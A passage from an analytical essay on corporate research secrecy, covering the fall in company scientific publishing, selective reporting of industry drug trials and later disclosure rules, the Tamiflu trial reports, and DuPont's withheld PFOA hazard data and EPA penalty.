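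The break-up therefore ended the arrangement that had paid for Bell Labs, but the lab's good research continued for some time. Competition was probably a slower and more lasting pressure, since AT&T now had more rivals that could profit from its discoveries. Companies that had never had a telephone monopoly also began publishing less, so the break-up can't be the main reason for the wider decline.

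### How far corporate publishing fell

Arora and colleagues measured that decline in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*. They collected scientific and engineering papers published between 1980 and 2006 and used the authors' stated employers to link them to publicly traded American companies. The sample contains 4,608 companies that spent money on research and development and had at least one patent. (The paper's introduction gives 4,068, but its data section and summary table give 4,608.) Employees of these companies wrote or co-wrote 452,297 papers, and just over half of the companies published at least one.

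Among companies that published, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60% over the period, while the average number of patents across the sample roughly doubled. An average can fall without any company changing its behaviour if new companies that publish little join the stock market. To separate this effect from changes in behaviour, Arora and colleagues first compared companies within each industry, then compared each company with its own past.

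| Comparison | Estimated change per decade (logarithms) | Approximate percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing companies, within each industry | −0.38 | −32% |
| The same companies, each against its own past | −0.20 | −18% |
| Companies already publishing in 1980–85, each against its own past | −0.25 | −22% |

Arora and colleagues treat the logarithms as percentages, which makes the declines look slightly larger. The estimated decline is about half as large when each company is compared only with itself, so new companies that published little account for a considerable part of it. Established companies also cut back. By the paper's own calculation, a company that published 19 papers a year would publish about 14 a year a decade later.

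These estimates hold a company's sales and research and development budget constant, so a growing company could publish as many papers as before and still count as part of the decline. IBM's scientists, for example, published 602 papers in 2006, about as many as the 594 they published in 1981 but half their 1992 peak of 1,212. IBM's patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

The fall was steepest in prominent journals. Papers in the top quarter of journals, ranked by how often other papers cite them, fell by about 27% a decade, while those in the bottom quarter hardly changed. The contrast is weaker when papers are ranked by their own citations, with the most-cited quarter falling by about 13% a decade and the least-cited quarter by about 8%. Arora and colleagues describe the least-cited group as stable, but the fall in their table is unlikely to be due to chance.

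Drug companies were the main exception, and published about a quarter more papers each decade. All of that growth came from less prominent journals, while the number of their papers in the most prominent ones fell by roughly a quarter, as it did in other industries. Part of the growth may have been reports of clinical trials, which the study doesn't separate from laboratory science. The increase is therefore weak evidence that drug companies became more open about their most important research.

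### Less research or less disclosure

Suppose two chemical companies each used to publish 100 papers a year and now publish 20. One has closed most of its laboratory. The other does as much research as ever but shares most of the results only with its staff. Their publication records look the same, but the two changes affect people outside the companies very differently.

When a company stops doing research, nobody gets the results it would have produced. A university with enough money could do the work instead, and the scientists who lost their jobs could use their skills elsewhere. When a company continues its research but keeps it secret, it knows things about its products that customers, regulators and academics do not. They have to repeat the work at their own expense or trust the company. They also can't check the research for mistakes and fraud. Physicists caught Jan Hendrik Schön's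 fraud at Bell Labs when they noticed suspicious similarities between graphs he had published. More public research funding is a sensible response when companies stop doing research, but secrecy calls for rules that make them disclose what they know.

Patents suggest that companies cut research for some reason other than science becoming less useful to them. The share of American patents that cited scientific papers rose from 10.6% in 1998 to 12% in 2008, and the cited papers stayed about ten years old on average. Inventors still relied on fairly recent science, although much of it may have come from universities and other companies.

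Investors seem to have come to value companies' scientific knowledge less. For companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the first decade of the study and about $295,000 in the second. Arora and colleagues reason that if research had become more expensive, existing knowledge would have become more valuable, much as higher building costs raise the price of existing houses. They tentatively conclude that doing research in-house had become less profitable.

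In *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi looked for reasons for the decline. Companies published less and patented more where competition from Chinese imports increased. Companies that narrowed their range of businesses also published less, and the difference in publishing between those that narrowed least and most was equal to 87% of the average number of papers. Bell Labs had benefited from being part of a broad company, which has more ways to use an unexpected discovery. These are correlations, though, and the published version discusses competition and narrower businesses only as possible causes.

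Secrecy is harder to rule out. Arora and colleagues argue that a company worried about rivals would first hold back applied work, because it is closest to a product. Yet publication fell most in prominent journals and, according to the 2015 version, in journals devoted to basic research. This is reasonable evidence that secrecy isn't the whole explanation. But basic discoveries are harder to patent than applied results, so companies may have more reason to keep them secret.

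Takeovers provide another test, because a buyer that planned to keep its research secret should still pay for good scientists. Arora and colleagues examined 26,884 acquisitions, though only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything. Up to 1997, buyers paid more for companies with more papers, but from 1998 to 2007 they did not. In the later deals, scientists at the acquired companies also published less after the takeover, which had not happened in the earlier ones. This fits a loss of interest in science, but if the companies for sale had become secretive too, their papers would no longer have shown how good their scientists were, and buyers could have valued the science without paying extra for papers.

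The best evidence that companies did less research comes from spending data rather than papers. Figures from the US National Science Foundation indicate that basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate research and development spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009, a drop of a quarter. The rest went to development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products. Over 24 years, the trend for established companies in the publication study implies a fall of about 45% in papers for a given budget. If papers fell in proportion to research spending, the shift to development would explain only about half of that fall.

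Secrecy and the rising cost of research may each account for some of the remainder. The comparison is crude, because the national figures also cover unlisted companies and depend on each company's own judgement of what counts as research. They also show that total business spending on research continued to grow slowly after inflation, even though companies gave a larger share of their budgets to development.

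At IBM, both changes happened together. In 1989 the company began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance points from patents. Its patenting rose sharply, and it released far fewer technical disclosures, which were short accounts of minor findings. Over the same period IBM directed its laboratories toward more commercial work, and its scientific papers began to fall after 1992. Publication data can't show how much of this decline came from IBM stopping research and how much came from it withholding results. Researchers would need IBM's internal reports and staffing records to find out.

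## Selective reporting in company drug trials, and the disclosure rules that followed

When a company publishes less, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has stopped doing research or started withholding it. They can tell with drug trials, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its mid- and late-stage trials, including unpublished ones. Researchers have compared the FDA's files with medical journals to count the missing results, and have found a great deal of selective reporting, which means publishing studies, or outcomes within them, according to how favourable the results are.

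### How a sponsor can shape a trial

A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial and is responsible for it. A sponsor testing a new antidepressant can compare it with a placebo (an inactive pill) or with an existing drug. Regulators usually want placebo comparisons, and a drug tends to look better against a placebo than against an effective existing drug. A sponsor that compares its drug with an existing one can pick a weak one or use an unsuitable dose.

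In *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, Ioannidis (2008) describes other design choices that may make the drug look better. Some trials first give everyone a placebo and exclude the people who improve on it. In theory this makes the placebo group do worse in the main trial, but researchers disagree about whether it does in practice. Trials also tend to exclude people with mild depression or other illnesses, and they typically last six weeks, though many patients take the drugs for much longer.

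Before a trial starts, its protocol names a primary outcome, the main measure by which the sponsor will judge the drug. The trial also records many secondary outcomes. If the drug does nothing, a standard significance test still has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit on any one outcome. Across ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers this figure, but a sponsor that can choose its main outcome after seeing the data still has a fair chance of finding a favourable result to report.

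Companies can also choose how to analyze their data. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. Both were published only in a single journal article that pooled their results. Pooling increases statistical power, but when Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses, the drug's advantage was still not statistically significant. The article got a significant result by also changing how it handled patients who dropped out. The planned method assumed that their scores stayed at the last recorded value, while the article used a different statistical model. The abstract reported the significant result, but readers had to reach the fifth page of the results section to learn that neither trial had succeeded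 alone.

Academic authors could object to such choices, but many have financial ties to drug companies. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined a random sample of 195 drug trials published in leading journals in 2013, and found that principal investigators had industry ties in 132 of them. Authors can also report a result accurately but interpret it favourably. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, cite an article that concluded that fluoxetine (Prozac) worked significantly better than placebo, even though the p-value for its main outcome was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If a trial produces no favourable results, the sponsor can leave it unpublished.

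### Whether company trials favour the company

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, looked for the combined effect of these choices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval, 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers on harms, too few to show whether company studies reported them differently.

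Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers have standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, tracked them afterwards and hid from them which treatment they were getting. Company studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better at hiding the treatment. But a trial can pass every check and still test a drug against a weak comparator, and reviewers can't check trials that were never published. The conclusions of company studies also agreed with their own results less often, which checks on methods don't detect.

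Companies may also be good at choosing drugs that work. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to test drugs it expects to succeed. If companies choose well, their trials would look better even if they reported every result honestly.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials of Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug's measured benefit was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, about half the average advantage of a treatment over the placebo or weakest drug in its trial (0.35 standard deviations).

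The objection is partly right, because Oostrom finds that companies fund more effective drugs than universities and governments do, and test them against weaker competitors. But the sponsorship effect remains when the drugs are the same. It was larger when Oostrom compared trials funded by different companies (0.25) than when Oostrom compared company-funded trials with trials whose funders had no stake in either drug (0.16). That makes sense if each company's influence favours its own product.

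The funders did not choose their trials at random, so some other difference between the trials could still contribute to the effect. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier, for example, and a drug might have had a run of lucky results around the time of its approval. Allowing for the time since approval reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. The comparison also relies mostly on older drugs, because few outsiders had tested the newer ones.

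Oostrom attributes most of the effect to unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients enrolled explained about 4% of it, although the true share could be as high as 45%. Adding the known unpublished trials to the data, each counted once, reduced the effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, since the sample had results for only 23% of 163 relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If all the missing trials resembled the known unpublished ones, they could account for about 90% of the effect. That assumption is strong, so 90% is best treated as a rough upper figure.

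### What the FDA's files revealed

Oostrom had to estimate how many trials were missing, but Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) were able to count them for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA and knew what its files contained. Companies have to send the agency their protocols before they run these trials, so they can't later hide a trial from the agency or change its main outcome without the agency knowing. The group obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They then searched for a published article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they found none.

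The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of these were published in journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were reported as failures. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, a rate of 94%, when the FDA's rate for all 74 was 51%. Each of the 11 trials presented as positive had failed on its planned primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and two gave more prominence to a different result.

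To measure how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, the researchers calculated an effect size, Hedges's *g*, for each trial:

*g* = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation of patients' scores

Many reports gave only a p-value and the number of patients. The researchers converted the p-value into a *t* statistic and used an equivalent formula:

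*g* = *t* × √(1/*n*<sub>drug</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>placebo</sub>)

The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. By the FDA's numbers, the published trials alone had an average effect of 0.37. This suggests that leaving out the unpublished trials added about 0.06, and the way the journals reported the remaining trials added about 0.04.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but their effects were modest, and selective reporting made them look larger. Ioannidis notes that four of the 12 had an effect size above 0.5 in the journals, while none did in the FDA's files. A British guideline body had proposed 0.5 as the smallest effect that matters to patients, though any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

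Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies were responsible. When a drug's manufacturer was not involved, weak results were only slightly less likely to be published than strong ones, so journals seem to have been willing to print disappointing trials.

The FDA's files were also incomplete because they covered only drugs that won approval. Ioannidis used a simulation to show how this can distort the evidence. Suppose a company tests a drug with a true effect of 0.20 in five small trials in each of 40 countries, and each country approves it only if the average effect there reaches 0.20. About half of the countries will approve the drug by chance, and their files will exaggerate its benefit even if the company runs and reports every trial honestly. The FDA also can't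 undo bias in a trial's design.

Selective reporting was less severe for antipsychotics. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) used the same method on 24 trials of eight antipsychotics and found that 20 had been published. Three of the four unpublished trials were not positive, compared with five of the 20 published ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

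Selective reporting also happens in trials that companies don't run. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* traced 55 trials of talking therapies for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and found that 13 never led to a publication. Adding unpublished data to the published comparisons with control groups reduced the estimated effect size of therapy by a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.39. Academics want striking results too, and drug companies have had trouble repeating many academic findings. Company drug trials have the added problem that the organisation deciding whether to publish stands to make money from a favourable result.

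### Registration and the duty to post results

The most widely used remedy is registration, publicly recording a study and its main outcome before anyone knows the results. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals, announced that they would publish only registered trials. For trials starting on or after 1 July 2005, sponsors had to register them before enrolling patients.

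The rule works because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. If it could wait, it could leave the failures unregistered, since it wouldn't want to publish them anyway. But an unregistered trial can't be published in these journals even if the drug does very well, so the company has a reason to register every trial, and there is a public record that the failed ones took place. Readers can also compare the registered outcome with the one in the article. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose by 73% in five months in 2005.

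Registering a trial doesn't force anyone to report its results. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which only about half of registered trials were published in a journal within two years of finishing. Some journals also accepted papers on trials that sponsors had registered late or not at all.

The United States made reporting results compulsory in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors must register the trials it covers within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) explains that they must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they finish collecting data on the main outcome. The results go straight onto ClinicalTrials.gov, so their release doesn't depend on whether the company or a journal editor thinks they are worth publishing.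 The detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017.

The law did not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry as of July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025). It exempts the earliest drug trials, observational studies and tests of behavioural treatments. It also requires only summaries, which are much less useful than patient records for checking the analysis.

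Enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing results, but Oostrom cites a 2020 investigation that found it had never done so, and estimates that fewer than half of sponsors' trials complied. By 2022, the uncollected fines came to over $5 billion, according to Turner and colleagues. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, was still doing so in November 2026. The agency does sometimes warn individual companies. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex over missing results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Such a letter gives a company 30 days to post its results before daily fines can begin.

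Recent figures suggest that companies and universities both disclose more when required to. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (2026) found results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 48% of 247 completed company trials in that country, but only 4% of 686 others. These figures don't measure compliance, because American law does not cover every trial in the registry. The pattern reverses for consent forms, which tell patients what they are agreeing to. American rules require federally funded trials to post one. *Availability of consent forms in ClinicalTrials.gov for industry-sponsored trials* (2025) found forms for only 21% of federally funded trials that began after the requirement took effect in January 2019, and for 0.6% of company trials from the same period.

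A law requiring companies to report trial results also can't help while a study remains unfinished. The FDA approves some products on condition that the company does further research. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that an analysis of FDA data found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) is more encouraging, reporting in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* that companies had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine out of ten drugs that needed it, and that most of the results were public. These findings can both be true because a company can finish a study years late.

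### Whether reporting improved

In their 2022 study, Turner and colleagues repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs, 74 trials | 4 newer drugs, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
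| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Difference as a share of the FDA figure | 32% | 21% |

The 2008 paper counted 3 of 36 failed trials as honestly reported, and the 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 for the same drugs. The later paper doesn't explain the change. In both papers, 40 of the 74 trials were published in a way that matched the FDA's verdict, so the researchers probably moved one published trial from the positive group to the negative one. The starting rate of honest reporting for failed trials is 8% by the first count and 11% by the second, which makes little difference to the size of the improvement.

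The finding that the effect-size gap halved is less certain. The main analysis included some doses whose approval was ambiguous. When the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, with an effect of 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA approves the doses that did best, and companies report successful results openly, so this comparison leaves out many of the results they would have had reason to hide.

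The improvement was also uneven across drugs. All eight of the newer negative trials that companies hid or misreported involved two drugs. Companies published none of the five negative trials of vilazodone and reported only two of the five for desvenlafaxine as negative. The two drugs approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, had five negative trials in total, all reported accurately. Since a company tends to have one publication policy for all of a drug's trials, the 30 newer trials are closer to four independent observations than to 30.

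A drug's approval date can be misleading, because companies may have run its trials many years earlier. De Vries and colleagues sorted a nearly identical set of 105 trials by when they finished. The unpublished negative trials had all finished before 2004. All 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones, if trials that appeared only in pooled articles are counted as published.

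Too much changed at once to credit this improvement to registration or any other single rule. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004 a lawsuit led GlaxoSmithKline to promise to publish its trials, and the journal editors announced their policy. The American law followed in 2007, and Turner's first study made selective reporting in antidepressant trials notorious in 2008. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them easier to publish. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but accept that publicity and lawsuits might have brought about much of the improvement without them.

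The law can't explain all of it. Of the 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later, the law required only 14 to register, yet the other 11 were published too. The journals' rule could explain those, as could a general change in what companies thought they could get away with. Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect shrank gradually after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials. But the effect kept shrinking after the 2007 law, and companies that registered early may have been more open in other ways.

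Companies that can no longer hide a trial may also present it more favourably. De Vries and colleagues found that 15 of the 77 published trials in their set reported a failed primary outcome as a failure, but only four of those 15 said plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* warns that such tactics may matter more as non-publication becomes rarer. Registration makes them easier to spot only if someone compares the registered plan with the article.

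### Access to the full data

A regulator can check a trial more thoroughly than a journal's reviewers can, because it receives the raw data and its statisticians can repeat the analysis. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but for eight of the 12 drugs in their 2008 study, Turner's team had to rely on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

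The FDA traditionally kept its reasons for rejecting a drug confidential, so outsiders learned the least about the products that did worst. It has recently begun to publish its complete response letters, which tell companies why it won't approve a drug as submitted. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) describes plans to disclose more of these letters. But Eva Temkin, an attorney at Arnold & Porter, believes that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations (RAPS, *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law*).

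More of the companies' own documents have become public in Europe. A clinical study report is a company's full account of a trial for regulators. It is often thousands of pages long and includes the protocol and detailed tables of results. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for reports on two obesity drugs. The agency refused, the European Ombudsman ruled against it in 2010, and the researchers got the documents more than three years after asking. The EMA then began releasing reports on request, and in 2016 it began publishing them routinely after removing personal and commercially confidential information. It paused most of this work in 2018, when it was short of staff and preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed it in 2023.

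Some companies share patient records voluntarily. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 with the device maker Medtronic, and Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. Each company gives Yale the authority to decide who may use its data, so it can't turn away researchers because it dislikes their question. YODA can't make a company join, however. Researchers submit a plan, and if Yale approves it, they analyse the records on a secure system and can publish what they find without the company's consent. In the first project, two outside teams found that a Medtronic bone-growth product had little or no clinical advantage over an ordinary bone graft.

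### The Tamiflu reports

Tamiflu, an influenza drug sold by the Swiss company Roche, was the best-known test of whether outsiders could get full trial reports. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, hoping it would prevent pneumonia and hospital admissions as well as shorten the illness. Britain alone spent £424 million. A Cochrane review had supported the claim that the drug prevented complications, relying on a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that only two of the ten had appeared in journals, so the reviewers could not check the other eight.

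Tom Jefferson and the other Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data in autumn 2009. Roche at first wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. That December it publicly promised the full study reports, then sent only parts of them. The European Medicines Agency supplied more in 2011. After a long campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche released the complete reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

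By then the reviewers had stopped using journal articles as evidence and worked through more than 100,000 pages of regulatory documents. Their 2014 review covered 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting. They found no reduction in hospital admissions, and the trials had defined pneumonia too loosely to show whether the drug prevented it.

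Other researchers reached a different conclusion in a 2015 *Lancet* analysis, paid for by a foundation that Roche supported. They used patient records from nine trials and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza who took Tamiflu. Jefferson's group had counted everyone who received treatment, because they suspected that Tamiflu interfered with the antibody tests used to confirm infection. Nobody outside Roche could have debated this before 2013, because the journal articles left out the necessary details.

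Governments had bought most of their Tamiflu stockpiles years before any independent researcher could read the trial reports. The dispute over those reports helped build support for the European Medicines Agency's decision to publish trial reports routinely. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu from the core part of its list of essential medicines to the complementary part, and limited its recommendation to severely ill patients in hospital.

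## Hazard data held by the manufacturer in industrial chemistry

In the 1930s DuPont's chemists published some of the basic science behind modern plastics. Decades later, the company failed to give regulators some of its most important findings about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. The plastics research brought DuPont prestige and recruits, while publishing the PFOA findings would mainly have helped its workers, its neighbours and anyone thinking of suing it.

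### What DuPont shared

In late 1926 Charles Stine, who ran DuPont's chemical department, persuaded the executive committee to pay for a continuing programme of fundamental research, according to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*. The magazine Distillations reports that in March 1927 the committee approved $25,000 a month, the hiring of 25 of the best chemists Stine could find, and a new laboratory that DuPont's chemists nicknamed "Purity Hall". The funding came to $300,000 a year, about 5% of DuPont's total research spending in 1930.

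Stine recruited Wallace Carothers, a young Harvard instructor who was already studying polymers. At the time, chemists disagreed about whether materials such as rubber consisted of very long molecules, as the German chemist Hermann Staudinger believed, or of clusters of small ones. Carothers used well-understood reactions to join small molecules end to end, so he knew the structure of the chains he made. DuPont let him publish this work, which greatly strengthened Staudinger's theory, as the Science History Institute's *Wallace Hume Carothers* explains. University chemists could build on his results without DuPont's help.

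DuPont became more guarded as the research approached a product. Carothers and his colleague Julian Hill described their first synthetic fibres in a journal in 1932, after DuPont had applied for a patent. Those fibres melted too easily for clothing. In February 1935 the group made the polymer that became nylon, but DuPont announced it only in October 1938, a month after receiving a patent on the fibre. The bargaining model of Gans, Murray and Stern would predict this caution, because a rival could have profited far more from nylon than from a general theory of polymers.

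DuPont's basic research declined during the Second World War and revived in the 1950s. According to *Central Research*, a short history of the company's main laboratory, publishing good work helped the company recruit scientists and improved its image. A paper on the health risks of a DuPont product would more likely have driven away customers.

### What the manufacturers knew about PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and break down extremely slowly. 3M and DuPont were the main American manufacturers. Starting in 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a PFAS also called C8, at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

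For decades, it was hard for researchers outside the companies to test PFOA. Few of them knew that people were exposed to it, and the companies held the medical records of the most heavily exposed people, their own employees. Researchers often use a radioactively labelled version of a chemical to follow it through the body. Unlike the patented mice that DuPont licensed to researchers, labelled PFOA was not on the market until at least 1990.

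Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared what the companies knew about PFAS with what was public. They read all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco, dating from 1961 to 2006. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, had obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. The researchers checked each document for six strategies that other industries, including tobacco, had used to influence science. They also searched a database of medical papers for public research on PFAS toxicity and found 595 papers from 1940 to 2002, only 66 of them published before 1980.

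The earliest internal warning came in 1961, when DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory reported that two dogs had died within two days of swallowing a single dose of PFOA's ammonium salt.

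The company could also decide which results counted as abnormal. In 1978 a DuPont physician found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees who worked near Teflon as in a comparison group. DuPont sent the samples to two laboratories, whose results followed similar trends. The laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the looser definition. It then found no conclusive evidence that the work had caused a health problem. A looser definition reduces the number of abnormal results in both groups, so it can't explain why the exposed workers had more of them.

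In a 1980 memo to employees, the companies compared the toxicity of C8 (PFOA) to that of table salt. Even if the comparison was true of a single dose, it was little guide to the effects of long exposure, because PFOA leaves the body so slowly. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the body takes about 4.37 years to remove half of it. If a person absorbs the same amount every day, the total in the body eventually levels off at about 2,300 days' worth (4.37 × 365 ÷ ln 2), so a small amount in drinking water can build up to a large amount in the blood.

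DuPont and 3M also surveyed pregnant workers. In eight pregnancies at DuPont, two babies had eye defects and a third had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In April 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 (PFOA) had caused birth defects at the company. Gaber and colleagues treat this statement as a denial of known harm, but eight pregnancies are too few to show what caused the defects, and a large independent study later found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects. The cord blood was much stronger evidence, because a single positive sample is enough to show that a chemical can pass from a mother to her fetus.

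Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew PFAS were toxic forty years before the public health community did. This figure overstates how long the companies kept the same finding to themselves, because it compares a 1970 memo on general toxicity with findings on human disease published from 2011. Outside researchers were reporting liver damage in animals in the 1980s, roughly twenty years after Hood's report. 3M also made some of what it knew public in 1980, when its medical director published a paper reporting fluorochemicals in workers' blood, though he concluded that the chemicals had done no harm.

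The 39 documents are also not a random sample, because a lawyer looking for evidence against DuPont had obtained them. They can show that a particular study existed and when, but not what share of its research the company withheld. The 41 boxes of material on PFOA that DuPont gave the EPA in December 2004 and January 2005 give a somewhat different impression. In a memorandum on its case against the company, the EPA notes that it already had most of this information, and that three of the studies it had not seen should have been reported.

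The sample may also make the companies look better than they were. One document records that executives wanted a memo destroyed, and similar records may not have survived. Gaber and colleagues found no evidence in the collection that the companies paid for favourable research and promoted it. But *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS. A 2026 review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, reports that 3M's researchers had found PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in fish as early as the 1970s.

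### The duty to report a substantial risk

Drug regulators see trial results before a new drug goes on sale, but DuPont had already used PFOA for 25 years when the United States passed its main chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in 1976. Section 8(e) of the act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty continues until the company reports the information or knows that the agency already has it.

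The reporting duty in section 8(e) covers only information a company already has. A company that never tests a chemical has nothing to report, so the duty by itself gives companies some reason not to test. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a risk is substantial, and the EPA can't easily challenge that judgement if it doesn't know the evidence exists.

The EPA learned about the cord blood from Bilott, who sent it copies of DuPont's documents in March 2001, almost twenty years after the company obtained the result. Until then, the agency had only animal data on whether PFOA reached the fetus. The documents also showed that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water in homes near its plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. In May 1997, the EPA had asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a hazardous waste permit. DuPont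 replied a month later and left out the 1981 data.

The EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004, and eventually alleged eight violations. Seven concerned section 8(e), and one concerned the incomplete answer in 1997. In December 2005 the EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, a total of $16.5 million. It was the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. DuPont did not admit liability (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*). Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from PFOA at about $1 billion a year, so the whole settlement equaled roughly six days of that revenue.

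In theory, the law allowed a much larger penalty. The EPA could seek up to $25,000 for each day that DuPont withheld the 1981 data, rising to $27,500 from early 1997. With 5,709 days at the lower rate and 1,495 at the higher one, the maximum for that violation alone was $183.8 million. But DuPont could have argued that the data merely confirmed earlier animal studies, so their absence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work. If that argument succeeded, the agency's own policy would have divided the penalty by 30. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit ruled out penalties for earlier days.

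| Possible ruling | Maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data |
|---|---|
| The EPA wins both arguments | $183.8 million |
| DuPont wins only on the time limit | $16.6 million |
| DuPont wins only on disruption | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins both arguments | about $0.55 million |

The last figure applies both reductions. DuPont might also have persuaded a judge that the five-year time limit barred the charge altogether. The EPA expected to win, but no judge had ever awarded it the daily maximum under section 8(e). DuPont's long silence helped its legal position in one respect, because more of the delay fell outside the time limit. A company that expects a penalty of this size may decide that withholding a finding is worth the risk, especially if it thinks nobody will discover it.

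### How trade-secret claims hide a chemical's identity

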